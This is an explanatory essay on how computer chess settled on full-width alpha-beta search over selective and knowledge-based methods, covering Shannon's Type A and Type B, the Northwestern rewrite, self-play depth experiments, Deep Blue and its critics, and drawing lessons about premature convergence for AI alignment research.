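# How a dominant method narrows a research field: computer chess and AI alignment

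## What does it mean for a research field to settle on one method?

Research fields often begin with several rival approaches to a problem and end up putting most of their people and money into one. Computer chess is a well-documented case. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin rewrote Chess, the Northwestern University program that had won the first three North American computer championships. They replaced selective search, which examines only moves that seem promising, with full-width search, which examines every legal move to a given depth. Slate and Atkin called this "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm" (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*). Most other programmers also adopted full-width search. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991), a set of conference panel statements, described the resulting style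 of program as "so successful that little else has been tried".

The strongest chess program of 2026 still searches deeply, but it scores positions differently from its predecessors. Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, won the January–April season of the Top Chess Engine Championship by 59 points to 41, its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It scores positions with a neural network, a function whose numerical settings come from training on examples. Stockfish's developers removed the last of their hand-written scoring rules in 2024. Chess programmers had long considered neural-network scoring impractical. In the late 1990s, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver wrote in *KnightCap* that deep search needs fast scoring, "ruling out the use of expensive evaluation functions such as neural networks".

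It is harder than the contrast suggests to say whether chess programmers made a mistake in the decades between, or a sensible choice that later hardware made obsolete. Some terms help in discussing this. A field's *research portfolio* is the set of approaches it is pursuing, with the people, money and computing power each receives. The *dominant method* is the approach that receives most of the effort and sets the standard for judging other work. A *minority approach* addresses the same problem by different means and receives a small share of the effort.

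### How a chess program picks a move

The possible continuations from a chess position form a *game tree*, with the current position at the root and a branch for each legal move, each reply to it, and so on. One move by one player is a *ply*, a term Arthur Samuel introduced in a 1959 paper on machine learning (Marsland, 1991, *Computer Chess and Search*). An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a tree two plies deep ends in roughly 1,200 positions and a tree four plies deep in about 1.5 million.

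No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game. The mathematician Claude Shannon made the point in the paper that founded the subject. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical game allows 10^120 variations, and that a machine checking one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A program therefore has to stop early and estimate who stands better. The part that does this is the *evaluation function*, which scores a position without looking further ahead. Shannon offered a rough one as an illustration. Each side gets 200 points for its king, 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight and 1 for a pawn. It loses half a point for each weak pawn (Shannon counted three kinds: doubled, backward and isolated) and gains a tenth of a point for every legal move open to it. The score of a position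 P is then

f(P) = White's total − Black's total.

The king's value is set so high that losing it outweighs everything else. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, the same number of pawns but one more isolated pawn, and five more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +2, which means White is about two pawns ahead. This method of scoring lasted a long time. In *Giraffe*, Lai (2015) analyzed the evaluation function that Stockfish then used and found nine groups of terms, including material, pawn structure, mobility and king safety.

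To get from scores to a move, a program uses *minimax*, a rule that assumes the opponent will always find the best reply. Shannon's example is a tree two plies deep. White has three possible moves, A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine final positions to score. High scores favour White, so Black will pick the reply with the lowest score. The lowest score after A is +1, after B it is −7 and after C it is −6. White picks the highest of these and plays A. A brilliant result somewhere among the replies to B would make no difference, since Black would not allow it. In symbols, White plays the move M_i that maximises

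min over j of f(M_ij M_i P),

where M_ij is Black's j-th reply to M_i. For deeper trees the program goes on alternating in the same way, working back from the last ply to the first.

A program can skip some branches without losing accuracy. Suppose it has already found that A is worth +1, and then finds that the first reply to B leads to −7. It can drop B immediately, because Black's other replies could only make B worse for White. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, and Lai notes that at best it lets a program search about twice as deep in the same time. A program that uses it still counts as full-width, because the branches it skips provably cannot change the answer.

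### Shannon's Type A and Type B

Shannon described two ways to limit the tree. A *Type A* program follows every variation to a fixed depth and then applies the evaluation function. Shannon expected such a program to be slow and weak. Three moves by each side give about a billion positions, so choosing a single move would take more than 16 minutes at one microsecond per position. Stopping every line at the same depth also produces absurd scores. Lai gives the example of a line that ends with a queen taking a pawn. The program counts the extra pawn but does not search the next move, in which another pawn takes the queen. Strong human players examine far fewer positions. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions before deciding on a move.

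A *Type B* program makes two changes. It follows forcing lines, such as a run of captures, until the position is quiet enough to score sensibly. It also rates each move before exploring it and drops the ones that look pointless. Full-width programs soon adopted the search for quiet positions, which Lai counts as a core part of virtually every chess engine. People continued to dispute whether a program should discard legal moves based on a guess, and "Type B" or "selective search" usually refers to this practice.

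Both types use minimax but differ in which moves they examine. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* defines Type B as a selective way of searching minimax trees, and Marsland and Björnsson's *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (1997) traces the early selective programs to the minimax principle. This is easy to miss because some histories use "minimax" to mean only the type that won. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the fullest social history of the subject, mostly uses the word this way.

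Selective search lets a program look further ahead while scoring fewer positions. Without alpha-beta pruning, a program that keeps only five moves in each position can look eight plies ahead by scoring about 390,000 positions, while a full-width program must score 1.5 million to look four plies ahead. But the selective program may discard a good move. Shannon warned that a move which leaves a piece open to capture often looks bad but is in fact very strong. According to Marsland and Björnsson, the early selective programs often missed good moves and played poorly as a result.

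### Measuring who is right

Chess programmers could settle many such arguments by playing games, and they had a good ruler. The *Elo* system gives each player a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts the share of the points the stronger one will take:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings are each expected to score half the points. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that a 200-point lead means an expected score of just under 76 percent. On the international scale, 2200 is roughly master level and 2500 is the requirement for a grandmaster. The world champion Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, and computers are now rated far above 3000. The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead, so Stockfish's 59 percent in the 2026 final corresponds to a lead of a little over 60 points.

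Few research fields have as good a way to test new ideas as computer chess had. A programmer could find out quickly and publicly whether an idea made the program stronger, on the same scale everyone else used.

### Healthy and premature convergence

Converging on one method can help a research field, because people and money are limited and a shared method lets researchers build on each other's work. Convergence is healthy when the field has seriously tested the alternatives and found them worse. *Premature convergence* means moving nearly all effort to one method before the evidence justifies dropping the others. It can happen because nobody tested the alternatives, or because researchers tested them only in ways that favored the dominant method.

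Selective search got a serious test. Slate and Atkin had won three championships with it, and they gave it up because they knew its faults from using it. Other capable programmers kept using it for years afterwards. A selective program called Chaos beat the rewritten Northwestern program at the 1974 world championship, and in 1980 it tied for first place with Belle, a full-width machine with purpose-built chess circuits. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One playoff is weak evidence, and it tested Belle's hardware as well as its method, but the result agreed with what programmers were finding elsewhere.

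Other ideas never got that far. One was the "method of analogies", in which a program that has worked out an exchange of pieces in one line uses the result to dismiss other moves that could not affect it. On the 1991 panel, Marsland found it remarkable that the method had not improved significantly in fifteen years, and that nobody had put even a simple form of it into a serious chess program. It may well have been a bad idea, but researchers had not tested it enough to know.

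Jonathan Schaeffer, another member of the panel, complained that the link between a program's speed and its results encouraged short-term projects, such as making a move generator 10 percent faster, at the expense of long-term ones, such as programs that learn. It is less clear that tournaments were unfair to learning programs, since everyone wants a chess program to play well against the clock. But an approach that needs ten years of development will lose every tournament for most of that time, and a field that judges approaches only by tournament results will drop it. The dominant method also affected how evaluation functions were judged. A deep search calls the evaluation function at the end of every line, so a slow function was considered bad however well it judged positions. Baxter and colleagues objected to neural networks largely for this reason, though they also thought it very hard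 to get a small network to judge chess positions well without search.

Robert Levinson, who wrote that little else had been tried, had a stake in the claim because he was building Morph, a program that learned patterns from its own games and looked only one ply ahead. In the same statement he conceded that the alternatives had "not fared well", because applying their knowledge took so much computing time. "Little else" was therefore too strong. A fair judgment of chess research in this period differs from one abandoned idea to the next, and there is no reason to expect other fields to be simpler.

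*Lock-in* is the state in which a method stays dominant because people have built so much on it, whether or not it is the best. Unlike premature convergence, which is a fault in the original decision, lock-in makes any decision hard to reverse, even one that was right when the field made it. By 2015, Lai wrote, the evaluation functions of the top engines contained thousands of lines of hand-written pattern recognisers that chess masters and programmers had tuned over many years. A newcomer had to beat all that work at the first attempt. Lock-in can end, as it did when Stockfish's developers removed their own hand-written rules, but somebody first has to develop the alternative until it beats the dominant method.

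### Why the question matters for alignment research

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It has a portfolio of approaches, as computer chess did. Some researchers work on post-training, which is further training of an already trained language model, on human or AI feedback or on written principles, to shape its behaviour. Others try to interpret a model's internal workings, or look for ways to supervise a system whose work is too difficult for people to check directly. These approaches compete for the same researchers and computing power.

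Alignment research has no measure as reliable as the results of chess games for comparing methods. A method may make present systems behave well in every test that people know how to run, yet rest on an assumption that fails once systems are much more capable, such as that a person can tell a good answer from a merely convincing one. A wrong choice of method may therefore stay hidden until systems are very capable, when mistakes do the most harm and there is least time to rebuild an approach that the field has abandoned. The consequences could be more serious than in chess, where programmers who chose the wrong method lost games. Diversity is still not automatically the right policy, because if very capable systems are close, a small field that spreads itself over many approaches may have none of them ready in time.

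## Why did computer chess settle on searching every move?

Shannon expected selective search to play better than full-width search, and for about twenty years most people who wrote chess programs agreed with him. But his 1950 paper helped full-width search get started. Ensmenger points out that the only program Shannon worked out in detail there was a full-width, or "Type A", program. Shannon began with Type A because it was simpler. He remarked that a computer built specially for chess, with a "chess organ" in place of the usual arithmetic unit, would be much faster, but he thought it would cost too much. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson built such a machine, Belle, at Bell Laboratories, where Shannon had written the paper. Thompson's experiments with Belle did a lot to persuade programmers that deeper search was worthwhile.

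### Keeping the best few moves

The first complete chess programs appeared in the late 1950s, and one of the earliest, by Alex Bernstein at IBM, was selective. A selective program has a plausible-move generator, which ranks the legal moves and keeps the best few ("best n") for further search. In Chess 3.6, the last selective version of the Northwestern program, the evaluation function both chose these moves and scored the final positions. Slate and Atkin called that function primitive, in passages that the Chess Programming Wiki quotes.

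Even a generator that seems good can omit the best move at least once in most games. Suppose it omits the best move 5 percent of the time. A game lasts about 40 moves, so the chance of getting through one without an omission is 0.95^40, or about 13 percent. With an error rate of 1 percent, the chance rises to about two thirds. To get through half its games without an omission, the generator would have to include the best move about 98.3 percent of the time.

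This calculation is rough because it treats the omissions as independent and ignores that the second-best move is often nearly as good as the best. In other respects it understates the harm done by selective search. Good moves are most likely to look bad in sharp positions, where missing them does the most damage. The program also uses the generator inside the tree to predict the opponent's replies. If the generator leaves out the one reply that wins a piece, the program will rate a losing move as safe and play it.

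Full-width programs made mistakes too, because they missed anything beyond the last ply they searched, a weakness called the horizon effect. If White can force a win in ten moves, a program that searches far fewer than 20 plies will not find it. But a faster computer let a full-width program search deeper with no extra work by its programmer. A selective program on the same computer still discarded the same good moves until somebody wrote a better move generator or used the extra speed to keep more moves, which made the program more like a full-width one. This difference is probably the biggest reason the field settled on full-width search.

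### What alpha-beta pruning saves

Searching every move would have remained impractical without alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a line as soon as the program can prove that one player would avoid it. As it searches, the program updates alpha, the score White can already be sure of, and beta, the score to which Black can already hold White. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described a form of the method in 1958, though Marsland traces the idea further back, to John McCarthy and his group at MIT.

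If White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and White then has two follow-ups to each reply, the tree has eight final positions. The program works through them from top to bottom.

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores of White's follow-ups | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | +5, +2 | scores both |
| 1 | b | +6, +4 | scores +6, skips +4 |
| 2 | c | +3, +1 | scores both |
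| 2 | d | +8, +7 | skips both |

After move 1 and reply a, White would take the follow-up worth +5. Black can therefore hold move 1 to +5, and beta is 5 for the rest of that branch. The first follow-up to reply b is worth +6, so Black would choose a instead, and the program skips the other follow-up to b. Move 1 is worth +5, which becomes alpha. After move 2 and reply c, White can get no more than +3. Move 1 already guarantees White +5, so the program drops move 2 without looking at reply d. It has scored five positions instead of eight and picks the same move as plain minimax.

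Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 how much this can save. In a tree with W moves in every position and a depth of D plies, a program that always looks at the best move first has to score

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding D/2 up and down. For the small tree this gives 4 + 2 − 1 = 5. For a chess tree with 35 moves in each position, searched to four plies, plain minimax scores 35^4 = 1,500,625 positions. With perfect pruning the number is 35^2 + 35^2 − 1 = 2,449, about 600 times fewer.

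The saving depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. In the worst order, it would have scored all eight positions in the small tree. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, explains why in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). To reject a bad move, a program needs only one good answer to it, which Hsu calls a refutation. If the move leaves the queen hanging, the program can stop examining it after confirming that the opponent can safely take the queen. The program saves time only if it tries that capture early.

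Alpha-beta did not decide the matter alone, because selective programs could use it too, and Chess 3.6 did. But it made Shannon's objection to Type A much weaker. If neither program prunes, searching all 35 moves to four plies means examining about 2,400 times as many final positions as searching the best five. If both prune perfectly, it means examining about 50 times as many (2,449 against 49). A full-width program still had to examine many more positions, but it spent little time on most of the pointless moves that had worried Shannon. It also saved the time that a selective program spends deciding which moves to keep.

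### The 1973 rewrite

Two engineering students, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, started the Northwestern program in their spare time in 1968. David Slate, a graduate student in physics, joined them the following year. The selective versions won the three championships that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) organised from 1970 to 1972. According to Bill Wall's *CHESS x.x Chess Program* (2020), the program won all three of its games in each of the last two championships, both in a field of eight.

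This record did not impress Slate and Atkin. In their chapter on the program, first published in 1977 and reprinted as *Chess 4.5* (1988), they explained the practical reasons behind its design. They thought they had been lucky, and that sooner or later Chess 3.6 would collapse in "a series of ridiculous, humiliating blunders", as the Chess Programming Wiki quotes them. By their estimate it played low class C chess, somewhere in the 1400s on the American rating scale. They had also patched the program every year for the next tournament, until it was hard even to find the evaluation function in the listing.

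Slate and Atkin had been unhappy with their plausible-move generator for years, although it was much like the ones in other programs. Then Peter Frey, a Northwestern psychologist, made a suggestion that set them thinking, and they dropped selection altogether. Frey favoured brute force at a time when most AI researchers did not, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Peter W. Frey*. Slate and Atkin were also bored with the previous year's program and wanted to use the tournament to test something new.

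Chess 4.0 entered the August 1973 championship only a few months after the rewrite and with little testing. It won three games and drew one in a field of twelve. The following January, it tied for third in a tournament with 50 human players and earned a performance rating of 1736.

These results are weaker evidence for full-width search than they look. Slate and Atkin had changed the search, the structure of the program and much of the code at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The old program had also been winning, and in 1974 the new one came second in both the American championship and the first world championship. Its later record is more convincing. Versions 4.4 to 4.9 won the ACM championships of 1975, 1976, 1977 and 1979, and Chess 4.6 won the world championship in 1977. Faster computers from Control Data helped, but full-width search was attractive partly because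 it could use them.

The 4.x programs also came closer to the best case for alpha-beta, because they were better at guessing which move to try first. They searched one ply deep, then two, then three, and used the best line from each search to order the moves in the next (*iterative deepening*). They stored positions they had already examined in a *transposition table*, to reuse the results when a different order of moves led to the same position. From version 4.5 they also used the *killer heuristic*, which first tries moves that have recently refuted other lines. None of these techniques requires a program to discard a legal move on a guess. Other programmers widely copied the design from the published description of Chess 4.5. In 1999 Hsu described all modern chess programs and machines as clones of it "in one way or another".

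Some programmers reached the same conclusion through their own work. Robert Hyatt's Blitz began as a selective program that used an evaluation function to discard moves in every position. According to Marsland, the time this saved was often not worth the risk. When the team got access to a Cray supercomputer, they switched to searching every move but kept much of the program's chess knowledge. The new version, Cray Blitz, won the 1983 world championship in New York. Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, still tied for second place there, its best result.

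### What another ply was worth

A programmer who gives up selection needs to know how much the extra computing will strengthen the program. Thompson tested this by having versions of Belle that searched to different depths play each other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results of this and later experiments. In the first, which Thompson published in 1982, versions searching three to eight plies played 20-game matches against versions one ply deeper, 100 games in all. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, with no sign of a limit. In the second, Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon had versions searching four to nine plies all play one another, again in 20-game matches, for a total of 300 games. The average gain was 217 points per ply, and it seemed to shrink a little from about six plies onwards.

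Twenty games are too few to measure such a gain accurately. A 250-point lead predicts a score of about 81 percent. Over 20 games, the usual 95 percent margin of error on that score is about 17 percentage points either way, so the true lead could be anything from about 100 points to more than 600. Heinz concluded that none of the self-play experiments before his own had measured the size of the gain reliably. His criticism is fair, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether deeper search helped, because the deeper side kept winning in program after program. Belle's playoff win over Chaos in 1980 was consistent with those results.

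The experiments also give the value of a faster computer. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5, which is close to the square root of 35 (about 5.9) that the formula for perfect pruning implies. Hsu's description of Deep Blue points to almost the same figure, since the number of positions grew about a thousandfold every four plies, or 5.6 times per ply. A factor of 5.5 is log₂ 5.5 ≈ 2.46 doublings, so if a ply is worth 250 points,

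gain per doubling of speed = 250 / 2.46 ≈ 100 Elo points.

Direct measurements gave similar figures. Peter Mysliwietz varied the number of processors available to the program Zugzwang and found an average gain of 109 points per doubling over nine doublings. Two other experimenters, the Szabos, found a gain of 156 points per doubling with a program running on Atari home computers.

Hans Berliner's team compared their machine Hitech with Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, and found that an extra ply of search was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. The difference may be due to chance, since each match had only 16 games. If it is real, search was partly making up for knowledge that Lotech lacked.

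Heinz then ran an experiment large enough to show whether the gain shrinks with depth. He had Fritz 6, a strong commercial program, play 17,150 games against itself. Of these, 2,500 checked that two identical copies scored about equally, and the other 14,650 made up seven matches in which one side searched a ply deeper.

| Depths in plies | Games | Score of the deeper side | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
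| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain per ply fell by half between seven and twelve plies. The deeper side lost roughly 11 percent of games at every depth, but as depth increased it won fewer and drew more. Heinz was 95 percent confident that the returns were diminishing. After Heinz extended every match to 3,000 games, Haworth reanalysed the experiment in *Self-play* (2002) and found that Heinz had been too cautious. Heinz had counted each draw as half a win and half a loss, which makes the results look noisier than they are. Haworth put the confidence above 99.9 percent when comparing matches two plies apart, such as 8 against 7 plies with 10 against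 9. Both analyses cover only one program, Fritz, and Haworth left open how far the result depends on it.

By then the argument between full-width and selective search was long over. Programmers in the 1970s and 1980s had relied on small, noisy experiments, which made the gains from deeper search look steadier than they probably were. But they were right that searching deeper helped at the depths their machines could reach, since an extra ply improved play even at twelve plies.

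### Tournaments, prizes and home computers

Full-width search beat "best n" selection for technical reasons, but those reasons do not fully explain why so many people adopted it so quickly, or why so few stayed with anything else. Ensmenger offers a social explanation, which starts with how easy the method was to use. A full-width program was simple to write and ran on almost any machine. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program, Microchess, into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions for home computers later sold more than 50,000 copies. The parts of a full-width program were also fairly independent, so a hobbyist could change the evaluation function without breaking the search, and see whether the program played better.

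Chess also already had ratings, tournaments and a written notation, which programmers took over. Ensmenger argues that these were especially useful in the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill report in Britain led to cuts in AI funding and researchers needed progress that outsiders could see. The Fredkin Prize, set up in 1980, added to the incentive by offering $100,000 for the first program to beat the world champion, with smaller awards for earlier milestones. Thompson and Condon won $5,000 in 1983, when Belle reached the rating of an American master.

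Most of this is persuasive, but some details are wrong in ways that affect the argument. Ensmenger writes that performance "scaled linearly" with processing power. Ratings rose with the logarithm of speed, by about 100 points for each doubling. A machine ten times faster gained about 330 points, and one a hundred times faster gained only twice that. The word "linear" may come from the Belle experiments, in which strength rose almost linearly with *depth*. Ensmenger's larger point still holds, because computers were getting faster exponentially, so a logarithmic gain produced steady progress. If speed doubles every two years, a program gains about 50 points a year, even if the programmer has no new ideas.

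Selective versions of the Northwestern program won the first three ACM championships, and Chess 4.0 won its first title in 1973. Ensmenger credits the first championships to Chess 4.0 and says programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after those wins. The news release for ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973) contains the same mistake, crediting the three earlier wins to a program "called Chess 4.0". Tournaments cannot have caused the first step away from selective search, because it was winning them when the champions gave it up. The prizes came later still. Tournaments probably did speed up what followed, once there was a published full-width design that kept winning.

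The method's simplicity, however, mattered from the beginning. Slate and Atkin had a new program ready to win a championship within months, which would have been much harder if they had first needed a better plausible-move generator. Marsland, who had written a selective program himself, gave a similar explanation in 1991. He credited hard work, simple ideas applied directly, a lot of public testing and better computers, and observed that almost every method proposed by reputable AI experts had failed.

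Programmers agreed on full-width search combined with an evaluation function that people wrote and tuned by hand. Ensmenger calls this approach minimax, but selective programs used minimax too. Full-width search and hand-written evaluation were separate choices, and the first had more evidence behind it. Slate, Atkin, Hyatt and others had tried selective search and found it inadequate. The Belle experiments measured the value of searching deeper, but they did not compare a hand-written evaluation function with a learned one. McCarthy and others came to doubt that the whole approach was good for science, which is a different question.

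### Deep Thought and Deep Blue

In 1984 an ACM panel discussed when a computer would become the unassailed expert at chess. Monroe Newborn, who organised the ACM championships, predicted it would happen in five years. Hyatt and another programmer, Tony Scherzer, expected it around the end of the century. Thompson thought it inevitable but gave no date, and Marsland said "never, or not until the limits on human skill are known". In 1981 Jim Gillogly, who wrote an early full-width program called TECH, had put the theoretical limit of brute-force search at about 13 plies in *Re: Limitations of brute-force programs*, a message to an online discussion group. Reaching that depth would have taken about 400,000 processors.

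Hsu wrote that one of his original goals for Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle were made a thousand times faster. Deep Thought played at the top of the field from 1988, when it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Its rating over 25 games was above 2650 on the American scale, which won the team the second Fredkin award of $10,000. It also won the 1989 world computer championship, despite several programming errors.

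IBM's Deep Blue followed, and played the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. The match was level after four games, but Kasparov then worked out the machine's weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough. For the rematch, his team put as much chess knowledge as they could onto a new chip and made speed the second priority. They also made the weights in the evaluation function adjustable so they could correct the machine's play between games. More work on the software could have made Deep Blue two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge.

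The 1997 machine used 480 of these chips, controlled by 30 processors, and searched about 200 million positions a second. In a typical 12-ply search, the processors handled the first eight plies and the chips did the last four. That depth is close to the limit Gillogly had estimated for TECH, but Deep Blue reached it with far fewer processors because each chip did the work of a supercomputer on this one task. Deep Blue's software followed forcing lines to about 40 plies, much further than other lines. The search was selective about which lines to extend, but the basic search still covered all the legal moves.

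Deep Blue won the match on 11 May 1997, when Kasparov resigned the sixth and last game. It was roughly a thousand times faster than Belle, the increase Hsu had wanted to try. At 100 rating points per doubling of speed, that should have added about 1,000 points to Belle's master rating of around 2200 and produced a machine far stronger than any human. Deep Blue seems to have been closer to Kasparov's level, around 2800, as one would expect if the returns from speed were diminishing. A more exact estimate is hard because six games against one opponent are too few for a rating, and IBM took the machine apart after the match.

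## What did computer chess give up, and how much did it cost?

Deep Blue's win disappointed some of the people who had worked on computer chess longest. AI researchers had called chess the fruit fly of their field since the 1960s, because it was easy to experiment on. Shortly after the match, John McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had started breeding racing fruit flies in 1910. There would be some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". He was complaining that programmers had stopped using chess for experiments and were building programs to win. How much the field lost depends on what the programmers gave up and how well it worked.

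### Programs that planned like chess masters

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wanted their program NSS, finished in 1958, to imitate the way human masters play, though their work on alpha-beta pruning later greatly helped full-width programs. The Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that NSS used rules of thumb from chess strategy to reduce the number of moves it had to explore. NSS needed more than an hour for each move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

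Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and an engineer, published a plan for a human-style program in 1970. The program, later named Pioneer, organised its search around attacks. A *trajectory* is the route a piece takes to its target. A *zone* adds the opponent's moves that could stop the attack in time, and the attacker's moves that could counter them. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Pioneer*, the program dropped every line that could not reach its goal in time. For example, if a rook needs two moves to attack a pawn, the program can ignore an enemy knight that needs four moves to defend the pawn. Reznitsky and Chudakoff, who worked on Pioneer, called it an attempt to follow the techniques of chess masters. Botvinnik wanted an extremely narrow search that could look very far ahead.

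Botvinnik's team never completed Pioneer. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, a former world correspondence chess champion, had admired Botvinnik's 1970 book and used its ideas in his own programs. But Berliner wrote in *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style* that he knew of no published game by Pioneer. Botvinnik had set 60 problems for the program, and his 1984 book showed it solving only one, a pawn ending that the leading programs of the time could solve in seconds. The published analysis contained a line in which a pawn captures the enemy king. In 1989 Botvinnik turned down an offer of a paid trip to the world computer championship and the use of a computer 100 times faster than the kind he had been using.

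Berliner was not a neutral judge, since he was building a rival program and thought Botvinnik's reputation was hurting his own standing with funders. But visitors to Moscow had a similar experience. According to ChessBase, a chess news site, when Ken Thompson, who built Belle, visited the project, Botvinnik's team explained how the program found a famous sacrifice but could not show the visitors the program or the computer.

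PARADISE, described in *Using Plans in Chess* (Wilkins, 1979), was a more modest planning program, and it worked. It used a large set of if-then rules to recognise patterns in a position and suggest plans, then checked the plans by searching only tens of positions. Because the search had no depth limit, PARADISE could follow a good plan far enough to find combinations as deep as 19 plies. But Wilkins designed it for sharp middlegame positions, and it did not play whole games.

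Berliner thought programs of this kind faced a basic difficulty. He estimated that a program would have to be 20 pages long to judge one of Botvinnik's published positions correctly without searching, whereas searching about 20 more positions would probably settle the question. Chess has many thousands of such situations, and somebody would have to write rules for each. He also thought no plan could anticipate everything that might go wrong, so a planning program would always need a search to test its plans.

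### Programs that compared positions or learned patterns

Barbara Huberman (later Barbara Liskov), a student of McCarthy's, dropped the numerical score in her 1968 thesis. Her program only had to decide whether one position was better or worse than another. Starting from a position p, it looked for a *forcing tree*, a set of moves that leads to a position better than p whatever the opponent replies. It then repeated the search from the new position until it gave checkmate.

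According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Huberman's program could force mate with king, bishop and knight against king from any starting position. This mate can take more than 30 moves, far more than a full-width program of the time could search. Her program rated a position as better if the enemy king was further from the centre or, once it had reached the edge, closer to a corner of the bishop's colour.

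The thesis covered only three simple endings. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) conceded that the method would not work for a full game, but he thought the idea deserved more attention. He argued that chess players compare related positions, while programs score each position almost independently.

Robert Levinson's Morph learned its chess knowledge from its own games. Levinson did not program it to value pieces. Levinson and colleagues describe some patterns that recorded which pieces attacked or defended which others, and some that recorded the balance of material, such as being two pawns up and a rook down. Each pattern had a weight between 0 and 1, an estimate of how good a position containing it was. Morph scored the position after each legal move by combining the weights of the patterns in it, and chose the move that looked worst for its opponent. After each game it added,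 deleted and generalised patterns and adjusted the weights to fit the result. When Levinson presented Morph in 1991, it had been fully working for three months. He mentioned encouraging signs but gave no playing results.

### Berliner's B* search

The best-tested alternative was B*, a selective search that Berliner began developing in 1972. A full-width program usually keeps searching until it runs out of time, even if only one move makes sense. Berliner wanted a program that could tell when it had seen enough. In the version that Berliner and McConnell (1994), in _B* Probability Based Search_, describe, each move has a realistic value, which is the best estimate of its worth, and an optimistic value, which is what it might be worth if its threats succeed. The basic rule is to stop when

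realistic value of the best move ≥ optimistic value of every other move.

Suppose move A has a realistic value of +1 and its only serious alternative, B, has an optimistic value of +2. The program cannot stop searching yet, because B might still be better. It can try to raise A's realistic value to +2, or to find a reply that lowers B's optimistic value to +1. Either would end the search, so the program works on whichever looks more likely to succeed.

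B* estimated how good a move might be by giving the player an extra turn and searching three plies ahead. This let the program calculate threats, since a threat is what will happen if the opponent does nothing about it. The final version also replaced the simple range with a probability distribution, because a move with several promising follow-ups is safer than a move with only one. In one test position, all but two of the 25 legal moves lost material. B* needed to expand only five positions to settle on the best move. It then briefly checked the opponent's replies and moved after a total of 22 seconds. Berliner and McConnell expected any full-width program to take the usual three minutes to decide.

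### Why the critics thought chess had stopped being science

Long before Deep Blue, in *Towards a New Chess Program* (1971), a memo kept in his computer files at Stanford, McCarthy called for "a more scientific approach" than that of any program in that year's ACM championship, with explicit planning near the start of the search. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) blamed sport and commerce for what had gone wrong. The tournament calendar encouraged programmers to think only one to three years ahead, and neither competitors nor companies selling chess computers had much reason to publish how their improvements worked.

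Research funders were also impatient, and some thought chess was frivolous. McCarthy once persuaded a manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, to support a student's thesis on pattern matching in chess, but the manager asked that the student not acknowledge the agency when publishing the work. McCarthy wanted chess organisers to also hold a contest in which judges would choose critical positions and programs would compete to solve them by examining the fewest positions.

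Other insiders shared his view. Mikhail Donskoy had helped write Kaissa, the Soviet program that won the first world computer chess championship, and Jonathan Schaeffer was also a chess programmer. In *Perspectives on falling from grace*, Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that chess had gone from a prominent part of AI research to a peripheral one. They blamed "engineering passing as science" and effort wasted on short-term gains, though they also saw signs of recovery.

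Schaeffer, speaking on the 1991 panel, was harsher. He objected that the race for speed rewarded short projects, and said that after more than 30 years nobody understood how search and chess knowledge interacted or what errors they introduced. He added that nobody was building tools for putting chess knowledge into programs. Ensmenger later went further, arguing that full-width chess distracted AI researchers from more productive work and yielded little fundamental theory.

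### The case for dropping the alternatives

The critics' programs had a weak competitive record. Pioneer never entered a tournament, PARADISE and Huberman's program handled only parts of the game, and selective programs such as Chaos had eventually fallen behind. Berliner, who had more reason than most to resent full-width search, still defended tournaments as the best test available. Around 1969 he had tuned his program J. Biit until it beat the leading program, MacHack VI, by 1.5 to 0.5. He chose openings that suited J. Biit and added moves to its opening book wherever it would otherwise have blundered. He later called this "manicuring" and thought that researchers who presented only chosen examples were doing the same thing. Weaknesses are harder to conceal in a tournament, where a program has to play whole games against unfamiliar opponents.

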